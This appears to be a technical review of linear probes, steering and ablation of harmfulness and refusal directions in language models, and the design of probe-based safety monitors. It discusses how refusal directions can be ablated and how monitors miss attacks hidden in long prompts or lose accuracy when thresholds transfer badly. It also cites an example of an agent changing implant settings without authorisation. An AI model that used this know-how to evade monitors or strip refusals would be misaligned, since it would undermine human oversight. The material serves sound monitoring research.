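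The source of the text may be the most important difference for interpreting a cosine near 0. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* also computed mean differences in OLMo-2 7B from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a separate set of short scenarios validated by psychologists. Directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 between the two datasets, while directions for different foundations within the main dataset averaged 0.41 with the same estimator. Sampling noise must have lowered the cosines between datasets, since each foundation had only five vignettes, and the vignettes also shared a neutral baseline. Even so, two directions for one concept can be nearly orthogonal when they come from different datasets. Interpreting the near-zero cosine between unsafe tool use and harmful content therefore requires comparing directions for the same risk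 from two benchmarks, which Jiao and Anderson did not do.

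## Whether the model itself uses separate directions: steering and ablation

A probe shows that a researcher can read some information from a model's hidden states, but not that later layers use it, because researchers train the probe on hidden states and labels without using the model's output. Two perpendicular probes for two harms could both be accurate even if the model responded to both harms through a single third direction, or responded to neither.

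Researchers test whether the model uses separate directions by changing its hidden states while it runs and observing what happens to its output. The clearest evidence of separate use would be that changing each direction affects the model's response to the corresponding harm but not the other.

### Two ways to intervene

Let v̂ be a direction scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it to the hidden state,

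x′ = x + αv̂,

where the researcher chooses α. Ablation removes whatever component the hidden state has along it:

x′ = x − (v̂·x)v̂.

Steering tests whether a direction is enough to change behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Steering adds αv̂ to an activation x, where v̂ is the unit vector along the direction, and ablation removes the component of x along v̂. Let f(x) be the log-odds that the model refuses a request, and let g be the gradient of f at x. For small changes, steering alters f by about α(g·v̂), and ablation alters it by about −(v̂·x)(g·v̂). Both changes depend on g·v̂, the sensitivity of f to movement along v̂. A probe's accuracy depends on how the classes differ along its weights and does not measure g.

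Ablation removes only the component already present in the activations, but researchers can make the steering coefficient α as large as they like. Steering along a direction whose cosine with g is only 0.1 has the same effect as steering along g if the push is ten times as long. By the same approximation, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically need a push 64 times as long, although the model's text would probably become incoherent before the push got that large.

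A merely correlated direction can pass a steering test. For example, a model might refuse whenever the first coordinate of its hidden state exceeds 2 and ignore the second coordinate, which tracks formal wording. Suppose harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (4, 4), with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The direction v̂ = (0.2, 0.98) mostly measures wording, yet it separates the two classes with an AUROC above 0.999. Adding 12v̂ to a typical harmless request raises its first coordinate to 2.4, so the model refuses. Ablating v̂ from a typical harmful request lowers the first coordinate only from 4 to 3.1, so the model still refuses. Adding 5.7v̂, which matches the distance between the class means, would not make the model refuse the harmless request. This is a reason to report steering results for several values of α and for random directions of the same length.

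Ablation can mislead too. If the model refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates exceeds 2, and harmful requests average 4 in both, the model still refuses a typical harmful request after either coordinate is removed, although it uses both. Later layers may also rebuild a signal that an earlier ablation removed. Conversely, ablation can change behaviour by damaging something else. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the mean-difference direction for refusal from seven models lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, by 3 to 8 points. Removing a direction optimised to leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged lowered them by only 2 to 4 points, so the mean difference carried more than refusal.

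Steering doesn't identify a unique direction for a behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven ways of writing the training prompts for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. The resulting vectors for each behaviour pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well on average. Two directions for the same harm might therefore differ about as much as directions for two different harms. Average effects can also hide variation between prompts, including some prompts where steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector.

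### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A model usually refuses harmful requests, so a probe for harmfulness will tend to detect refusal too, and vice versa. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these properties in three chat models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction with the hidden state at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. Both states can reflect the whole instruction.

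The first experiment examined harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At each position and layer, it compared their states with the mean state of refused harmful instructions and the mean state of accepted harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful instructions were closer to the harmful mean, and refused harmless instructions were closer to the harmless mean. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the states grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama2, the reversal appeared only in later layers.

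These comparisons are more informative than accuracy on ordinary examples, where the two labels coincide, but they still allow shortcuts. The refused harmless instructions came from XSTest and many of the accepted harmful ones from Sorry-Bench, while the typical refused harmful instructions came from two other datasets. Differences in final punctuation, the shortcut described earlier, could therefore affect the states at the end of the instruction.

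Zhao and colleagues then computed a mean difference at each position and called the first the harmfulness direction and the second the refusal direction. Both directions mainly contrast refused harmful instructions with accepted harmless ones, but at different tokens. The support for their names therefore comes from the exceptional cases and from steering.

In Llama2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine of about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues call this low, comparing it with the average cosine of 0.57 between the hidden states of refused instructions and the refusal direction. But a cosine between a state and a direction is a different quantity from a cosine between two directions. A better comparison is Llorente-Saguer's earlier result, where two harm directions for the same label, one from max-pooled prompts and one from the last template token, had a cosine of about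 0.3. Much of the angle between harmfulness and refusal may therefore come from taking the two directions at different tokens.

### The reply-inversion task

Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless instructions made the models refuse some of them. In Llama3, the refusal rate peaked at 94% with the harmfulness direction (at layer 9) and 100% with the refusal direction (at layer 11). In the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. Since both directions can cause refusals, this experiment can't show that they do different things.

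Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a harmful instruction calls for agreement. They added a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A refusal might also begin with "No", so if steering only produces the language of refusal, the answer for a harmless instruction should remain "No". It should change to "Certainly" if steering makes the model treat the instruction as harmful. The table gives the typical results for Qwen2.

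| Instruction | Answer without steering | Steering | Typical answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Towards refusal | No |
| Harmless | No | Away from refusal | Certainly |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from harmfulness | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from refusal | Certainly |

The second row proves little by itself, because the answer was already "No". The third row is stronger evidence, because a harmless instruction would still get "No" if moving away from refusal made it seem less harmful. The answer changed to "Certainly" instead, which suggests that this direction controls whether a reply sounds like agreement or refusal, whatever the question. The harmfulness direction changed the answers in the first and fourth rows as a changed assessment of harm would. Results were similar in Llama3 and with other wordings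 of the question.

The comparison is weakened because the two interventions differ in which tokens they change as well as in direction. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the template. When they restricted the refusal direction to the instruction in Qwen2, it had almost no effect on the answers for harmful instructions, which fits their view that refusal forms at the template tokens. They also had to choose the wording of the added question for each model, because the smaller models sometimes ignored it and answered the original instruction. They describe the work as an existence proof rather than a full account, and it covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

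The separation persisted when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but their representations of those instructions, measured at the end of the instruction, were almost as similar to the harmful mean as before. The training changed the models' responses much more than the information available to a probe.

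### Directions for separate categories of harm

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in CatQA, a dataset of harmful questions sorted by type. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories. The corresponding average for the refusal directions was 0.89. They conclude that harmfulness is more specific to each category than refusal, which is much the same for all.

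If the categories shared their harmless instructions, as the general procedure suggests, the cosine of 0.6 between harmfulness directions is only slightly above the 0.5 that a shared safe class can produce for unrelated harms. The gap between 0.6 and 0.89 is harder to explain this way, because the same examples went into both sets of directions. The gap fits a process in which several kinds of harm lead to one kind of reply, although more sampling noise in the harmfulness directions would also lower their cosines.

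Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test using steering. They took instructions from the hate category, added the question about harm, and pushed the hidden states away from harmfulness using directions from different categories. The next table shows the share of answers that changed to "No" at the best layer for each direction.

| Source of the harmfulness direction | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|
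| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

A direction from another category can thus work perfectly or rather badly. The average direction could do poorly even if the categories have something in common. If all pairs of category directions had equal lengths and a cosine of 0.6, their average would have a cosine of at least √0.6 = 0.77 with each of them. But the average would also be shorter, and adding it without rescaling would move activations along any one category's direction only a little over 60% as far as adding that direction itself. Scaling all the directions to the same length before comparing them would show how much of the difference in results comes from the angle.

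Detection results also suggest that the harmfulness direction depends on the category. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares an instruction's hidden states with the mean hidden states of harmful and harmless instructions. On eight categories of unsafe text from OpenAI's moderation dataset, the detector for Qwen2 caught 20% to 51% of the examples. Adding a small number of examples from the tested category, such as 50, raised this to between 83% and 95%. But these texts are often comments rather than instructions, so the low initial figures may be due to their format as much as to the kind of harm. The figures also don't measure false alarms.

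### How the angle changes with depth

The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions differs greatly between layers, which a single average hides. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the same two token positions as Zhao and colleagues. The cosine peaked around layer 12 of 32 and fell through layers 20 to 28. They describe the directions as entangled at layer 12 and nearly orthogonal at layer 27.

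Zhao and colleagues found that steering worked best in the closely related Llama3-8B at layers 9 and 11, which are near this peak. Steering along the harmfulness direction at these layers probably also moves activations somewhat along the refusal direction, which may partly explain why it caused so many refusals there. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, with no comparable peak in the middle layers. Whether harmfulness and refusal count as near-orthogonal therefore depends on both the layer and the model.

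Chua and colleagues computed two more directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. One contrasts harmful answers with benign ones, and the other contrasts refusals with harmful answers. Some of the resulting cosines in Qwen2.5-7B are surprising.

| Pair of directions in Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 12 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness in the prompt and in the answer | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Refusal in the prompt and in the answer | 0.10 | 0.30 |
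| Harmfulness and refusal, both in the answer | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Two directions for the same concept at different positions are further apart than two directions for different concepts at the same position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two answer directions fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27. The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions is therefore hard to interpret as a property of the concepts alone.

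Chua and colleagues report that the general structure recurs in five model families. But they chose the layers for this comparison using a score that favors a low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions, and a high cosine between the prompt and answer versions of each direction. Some of the agreement between families therefore results from the choice of layer. Even at those layers, the separation in the prompt varied, and they describe it as least clear in Mistral and Qwen. That is hard to reconcile with the low cosines they report elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B.

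They then fine-tuned models so that harmful inputs produce large components along both directions and harmless inputs along neither. In Llama-3.1-8B, average compliance with disguised harmful requests fell from 43% to 9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 16% and led the model to refuse 24% of harmless prompts on XSTest instead of 4%, so the added objective evidently had an effect of its own. This shows that training can tie the two directions to refusal, but not how the original model used them.

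### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

If two directions u and v have a length of 1 and are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the component along u untouched:

u·[x − (v·x)v] = u·x − (v·x)(u·v) = u·x.

Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the component along the other unchanged only at the point of the intervention. Later layers compute new values from the changed state, so the ablation can change the other component there. Suppose a hidden state is (4, 2) and the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (4, 4). If we ablate the first coordinate before that layer, the output is (0, 2), so the second coordinate is 2 instead of 4.

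Wollschläger and colleagues looked for this effect in real models. They took the mean-difference direction for refusal and used optimisation to find a second, exactly perpendicular direction that also influenced refusal. They then ablated one direction while running the model on 128 harmful instructions, and measured the cosine between the last token's hidden state and the other direction at every layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

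This led them to propose a stricter criterion, which they call representational independence. Let x_l be the normal hidden state at layer l, and let x_l^(v) be the state at that layer when v has been ablated there and at all earlier layers. Two directions u and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, for every layer in the set,

cos(x_l, u) = cos(x_l^(v), u) and cos(x_l, v) = cos(x_l^(u), v).

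Removing one direction doesn't change the hidden states' component along the other. But ablation shortens the hidden state, which increases its cosine with every perpendicular direction. If the state has a cosine of 0.3 with v, removing v raises a cosine of 0.20 with u to 0.21. This can't explain the observed decrease in cosine.

To find independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty on the squared changes in these cosines, averaged over layers. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction that influenced refusal, though it and the mean-difference direction barely affected each other. They repeated the search to find several more, constraining each to be independent of all the earlier ones. Every new direction affected refusal clearly more than random vectors did, but later ones had weaker effects. Ablating several of them together had a larger effect than ablating one, whereas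 combining mean-difference directions from different layers did not increase the effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal, contrary to Arditi and colleagues' (2024) earlier proposal that a single direction controls it. The additive effects support the conclusion that there are several mechanisms. However, the search used the same target answers for every direction, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. The penalty also covered only the last token of harmful instructions, so the directions might still interact at other tokens or on other inputs. And an optimiser searching thousands of dimensions may find directions that can change refusal but that ordinary prompts rarely affect. To address this, they showed that some specially constructed prompts do reduce the component along the first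 independent direction, but this doesn't show how much that component varies in normal use.

Perpendicular probe directions can influence the same behaviour, and they can also influence each other. For example, a model that refuses a request because it is harmful has to pass information from the harmfulness direction to the refusal direction, so the two would probably fail the test of independence even at a layer where their cosine is zero. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post, reports two orthogonal refusal directions related to two categories of harm, but concedes that geometrically distinct components may not be causally distinct.

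### Steering with general and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-8B with general and domain-specific truth directions found by repeated deletion, to see which ones affected its answers. The test used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. For each question they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and computed

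log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

with and without steering at layer 15. A positive change means that the model distinguishes the two answers better.

Steering changed the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by an average of +0.05 across 14 domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general direction. These effects are small, multiplying the odds by 1.05 and 0.93. The changes were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore adjusted the model's confidence without reliably correcting mistakes, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge.

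The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but it raised the wrong answer's probability more. Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, which is close to the training data for many of the specific directions, while the general direction also reflects sycophantic lies. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. The second is that if the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, the model may not use it as a unit. In that case it would be suitable for monitoring but not for steering.

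The experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it compares one general direction with the average of 14 others on only one type of question and at one steering strength. A test on sycophantic answers might rank the directions differently. Ablating the general direction would also help, since the model might use that direction even if steering with it works poorly.

### An ablation check for safety probes

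Researchers often validate a safety direction by showing that it detects a behaviour and can steer it. An independent researcher proposed in a forum post that they also ablate the direction and check whether the behaviour changes. The post covers refusal and sycophancy in several model families, with directions from both mean differences and logistic regression. Almost all the directions detected the behaviour well, with AUROCs of at least 0.91, and all of them reportedly could steer it, but ablating them often failed to reduce it. For sycophancy in Llama 3, only removing the mean difference reduced the behaviour. For refusal in Gemma 2, only removing the logistic regression weights did, and removing the mean difference raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points.

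The proposed check has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary mean difference and a second version after removing the direction along which examples vary most within each class.
2. Use the ordinary version if the two have a cosine of at least 0.80, and the second version otherwise.
3. Ablate the chosen direction and compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour.
4. Accept the direction if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

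The reason for the second step is that an irrelevant property may dominate the mean difference. Ablation may then remove that property but leave most of the part that the model uses.

The check confirmed a direction in 17 of 22 cases and raised an alarm in the other 5. The post describes all 22 outcomes as correct, but this is much weaker evidence than it sounds because the author chose the 0.80 threshold using the same cases, and the ablation test itself largely determines which directions count as ones the model uses. An alarm may also be false if later layers restore the missing signal. The author calls the threshold a proof of concept and is least confident that it will carry over to other behaviours.

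The general idea is sound even if the threshold is not. A researcher could ablate the nearly orthogonal directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content one at a time, measuring both behaviours after each ablation. If removing the tool-use direction changed how an agent handles a badly described tool but not how it responds to a request for weapons, and removing the harmful-content direction did the opposite, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the directions separately than the angle between them.

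## Building a monitor from near-orthogonal probes

To build one monitor for several risks, a developer can train a joint probe on examples of every risk, add the scores of separate probes, or give each probe its own threshold and raise an alarm when any score exceeds its threshold. These choices lead to very different error rates when the probes' scores are uncorrelated.

### One threshold or several

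Suppose a monitor uses one probe for each of two risks. On harmless text, both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated. Each risk raises its own probe's score by D = 3 and leaves the other score unchanged. Each probe then has an AUROC of Φ(3/√2) = 0.98 on its own risk.

The sum of the two scores also rises by 3 when either risk is present, but its standard deviation is √2 because it contains the noise of both probes. The separation falls to 3/√2 = 2.12 and the AUROC to 0.93, the same as for the joint probe in the earlier toy example. If the two risks appear equally often in the training data, the best single linear score weights both probes equally, so the joint probe and the sum are the same detector.

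Separate thresholds keep the noise of one probe out of the other's decision, but their false alarms add up. If each probe flags 1% of harmless texts, together they flag 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. At this setting the monitor detects 75% of the examples of each risk. To keep the total false-positive rate at 1%, each probe may flag only about 0.5% of harmless texts, and detection drops to 67%. The summed score detects 42% at the same total false-positive rate. The gap widens with more risks, as the next table shows for a total rate of 1%.

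| Number of risks | Detected with separate thresholds | Detected with the summed score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 55% | 16% |
| 10 | 47% | 8% |

The choice matters less for stronger probes. With two risks and D = 6, the summed score still detects 97%.

With separate thresholds, the developer can also see which risk caused an alarm and accept more false alarms for a more serious risk. But separate thresholds require training data labelled by risk and enough harmless text to set each one. A joint probe, like the earlier one for textual and physical danger, needs only safe and unsafe labels.

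### Correlated scores

The calculation requires a low correlation between the two scores within each class. A low plain cosine between the weight vectors isn't enough. Let c be the covariance-weighted cosine, computed within classes. If both probes are the best linear probes for their tasks and the covariances are equal, each risk also raises the other probe's score by cD, and the summed score has a separation of

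D√((1 + c)/2).

In the earlier table of four probe pairs, one pair has a plain cosine of 0 and a weighted cosine of 0.80. For D = 3, the sum of these two probes has a separation of 2.85 and an AUROC of 0.98, so adding the scores barely weakens detection. Another pair has a plain cosine of 0.98 but uncorrelated scores, and its sum has an AUROC of 0.93. The pair with a weighted cosine of −0.80 does worst, with an AUROC of 0.75, because each risk lowers the other probe's score. If the probes raise separate alarms instead, two that each flag 1% of harmless texts together flag about 1.6% when their scores have a correlation of 0.8, because they often flag the same texts.

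Low correlation helps when both detectors target the same risk. If that risk raises each of two uncorrelated scores by 3, their sum rises by 6 while its standard deviation is still √2. The separation grows to 4.24 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.999.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined a linear probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4 with a separate language model fine-tuned to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, a weighted average of the two scores stopped more attacks than either detector alone. It also did better than a pair of fine-tuned language models, whose scores were more correlated with each other. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test set, which inflates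 the result somewhat, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

### A joint probe for agent records

Jiao and Anderson argued for a joint probe because the directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content are nearly orthogonal, so one linear classifier can give weight to both. They trained this probe on six agent benchmarks, giving each class of each benchmark the same total weight, and also broke down its score by coordinate. They used validation data to choose layer 22 of Qwen3-4B and an input that concatenates the last-token state with the average over all tokens. The probe therefore has 5,120 weights and a bias, although the breakdown covers only 2,560 coordinates.

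Their measure of performance is macro-F1. The F1 score for one class is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of records assigned to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of the class's records that the detector finds. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes, here as a percentage. A detector that calls every record safe gets about 33 on a balanced benchmark. Random guessing would average about 49 on these six.

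The next table compares the probe on Qwen3-4B with AgentDoG-4B, the strongest open guard model in the comparison. In the first two result columns, the probe's training data include other records from the tested benchmark. In the last two, Jiao and Anderson left that benchmark out of training and tested on all its records.

| Benchmark | Probe, benchmark in training | AgentDoG | Probe, benchmark held out | AgentDoG |
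|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 92.7 | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 44.7 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 81.4 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 43.3 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 48.2 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Average | 80.7 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The probe's lead over the guard shrinks from 18.4 points to 1.5 when the benchmark is held out of its training, and it then leads on only two of the six benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B instead of Qwen3-4B, the probe's held-out average is 58.3, below the guard's. A more complex readout that combines coordinates from many layers keeps a modest lead over the guard, scoring 65.7 and 63.5 for the two models.

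Most of the probe's large lead therefore seems to come from training on the same benchmarks. Choosing a separate threshold for AgentDoG on each benchmark narrows the lead only slightly, raising the guard's average to 65.5. Fully fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the probe's training data gives 84.2, 3.5 points better than the probe. The probe's advantage over fine-tuning is its shorter training time, 0.36 hours instead of 2.11.

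TraceSafe shows the largest drop, from 77.5 to 41.7, and gaps in the training data may be part of the reason. More than half of its unsafe records involve a mismatch between an action and the description of the tool it calls, a problem that is rare in the other five benchmarks. If that risk has its own direction, training without examples of it would not push a probe's weights toward that direction. Jiao and Anderson similarly conclude that data on one form of risk should not count as coverage of the other. As with the joint probes for truth, good performance on the training tasks is weak evidence of good performance on a new one.

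A badly placed threshold could also have caused much of the drop, because macro-F1 depends on the threshold as well as the ranking. On TraceSafe, recalibration alone raised the score of another guard model, Qwen3Guard-4B, from 34.7 to 64.9. Reporting AUROC for the held-out benchmarks would help distinguish the two explanations.

A single threshold also causes a problem when the monitor has to act before a record is complete. In one of Jiao and Anderson's examples, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorisation. The monitor's score was already 0.81 after the patient's request and rose to 0.90 when the agent made the change. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would have stopped the agent before it did anything wrong. A developer with separate probes could apply the harmful-request probe to the request and the tool-use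 probe only when the agent calls a tool, though Jiao and Anderson did not test this design.

### Replacing the monitored model

A probe reads the hidden states of one model, so a developer who replaces that model has to check whether the probe still works. Tsatsos applied each of his four base-model probes unchanged to two successors of its base model: a distilled reasoning model, trained on text written by a stronger model, and an instruction-tuned chat model. From base model to successor, the mean-difference direction between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°. On XSTest, the probes' AUROCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and larger rotations did not go with larger losses.

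The difference between class means can rotate without harming an existing probe. Suppose the mean difference in the old model is (3, 0), each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. In the new model the mean difference is (3, 2), a rotation of 34°. The old probe still has a separation of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98. A new probe could also use the second coordinate and reach a separation of √13 ≈ 3.6, so the old probe keeps 83% of the available separation, which is the cosine of 34°.

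Tsatsos used this cosine to predict that, if the classes form equal round clouds, the old probe should keep a share cos θ of the separation that a newly trained probe achieves, with separation calculated as √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC). For the distilled models, the predicted share was 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. This could happen if the direction rotated partly into noisy coordinates. If the second coordinate in the example has a standard deviation of 2, a new probe reaches a separation of only √10 ≈ 3.16, and the old one keeps 95% of it. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory, and the instruction-tuned models did not show it consistently.

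Transferred probes still had AUROCs 0.006 to 0.033 lower than probes trained on the successors. The old threshold can fail even when a probe ranks prompts well. On the distilled models, the probes' default threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 42% on the base models. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

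Llorente-Saguer's harm direction for Gemma-3, which lost most of its detections in the earlier transfer example, had rotated much further than those of three other small model families. The table compares the base model's mean-difference direction with the instruction-tuned model's own direction, both tested on the instruction-tuned model. True-positive rates are at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Family | Rotation | AUROC, base direction / own direction | True-positive rate, base direction / own direction |
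|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 / 0.987 | 0.815 / 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 / 0.975 | 0.597 / 0.643 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 / 0.988 | 0.754 / 0.827 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 / 0.979 | 0.175 / 0.751 |

In Gemma-3, the angle alone would predict that the old direction keeps 29% of the separation. The AUROCs imply about 70%, so the angle again underestimates how much is kept. AUROC, however, overstates how much the monitor detects. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.922 would correspond to a true-positive rate of 0.37, about twice the measured value. A developer who replaces a model should therefore set a new threshold and measure detection at the false-positive rate the monitor will use.

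Neither Tsatsos nor Llorente-Saguer tracked two risks across a change of model. In a successor model, one risk's direction could rotate towards another's, so that an old probe starts responding to both. Testing each probe only on its own risk would not reveal this.

### Probes in deployed safeguards

Deployed safeguards need false-positive rates well below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. A linear probe scored every exchange and passed about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned language model. The system then combined both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the language model at 0.45, and flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. In about 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability.

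The system needed about 40 times less computation than an earlier one that ran a language model on every exchange. Only part of this saving comes from the probe, because the earlier system also used an older model. The new system needed about eight times less computation than a two-stage system that used a small language model as its first stage. Probes need little computation because they use hidden states that the monitored model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

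In the worked example with two risks and D = 3, separate thresholds detect 87% of harmful cases at a total false-positive rate of 5.5%, while the summed score detects 70%. At a total false-positive rate of 0.05%, separate thresholds detect 32% and the summed score detects 12%. These results suggest that separate probes of this strength could select exchanges for a second check but could not make the final decision alone.

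In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that the company has since deployed. To choose thresholds, they weighted false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. They weighted false positives on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks less than half as heavily as missed attacks, because an occasional mistake there is acceptable. The weighted error in the next table uses the same weights and covers all nine of their test sets.

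| Detector | False positives, ordinary short prompts | False positives, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, highest window of ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
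| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The linear probe that averages over tokens misses almost every attack in a long prompt. The ordinary long prompts average over 900,000 tokens, and at that length, 100 tokens scoring 10 points above the rest raise the average by only 0.001. Taking the highest moving average finds these attacks, but it gives harmless text many more chances to trigger an alarm. Choosing between a summed score and separate alarms involves a similar trade-off between diluting a signal and accumulating false positives.

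The attention probe handles both problems better, although Kramár and colleagues trained it only on shorter prompts. Training another attention probe on long prompts as well gave a slightly lower weighted error, 2.4%, but took 22 times as much compute. The attention probe passes each hidden state through a small neural network before scoring it, so it has no single weight vector to compare with another probe's. Developers can still measure how strongly the scores of two such probes correlate and how well each probe transfers.

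Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. Their system uses two thresholds to accept prompts with low probe scores, flag those with high scores, and send the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, at about one fiftieth of the language model's cost, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Each company's paper concentrates on one kind of misuse, so neither tests how to divide an allowed number of false alarms among probes for several unrelated risks.

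### What to report

Several of the results above are hard to interpret because they lack a reference value. Tsatsos, for example, found cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 between the weights of base-model and distilled-model probes. He cautions that these cosines do not measure rotation, because he did not measure how much two probes for the same model differ.

Measuring performance at low false-positive rates also requires enough harmless data. Llorente-Saguer recommends using the lowest false-positive rate that the harmless data can support, and describing those data. His test set has 750 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate means only seven or eight false alarms. At 0.05%, a developer would need 20,000 harmless prompts to expect ten.

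A report on several probes should therefore state:

- the data for each task, including the source, labelling rule, number of examples and performance of a text-only baseline;
- the safe class for each task, and whether different tasks share examples or draw on the same source;
- the layer, token position or pooling method, estimator and penalty, with cosines from neighbouring layers;
- the coordinates of the weight vectors, including any means and standard deviations used to standardise the hidden states;
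- the same-task cosine at the sample size of the final probes, preferably with a second value from different datasets for the same risk;
- the covariance-weighted cosine, with a description of the texts behind the covariance and the proportion of harmful examples among them;
- the full transfer matrix in AUROC, with a second version in true-positive rates at a fixed false-positive rate;
- the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate for each probe and for the whole monitor, with the number and source of the harmless examples.
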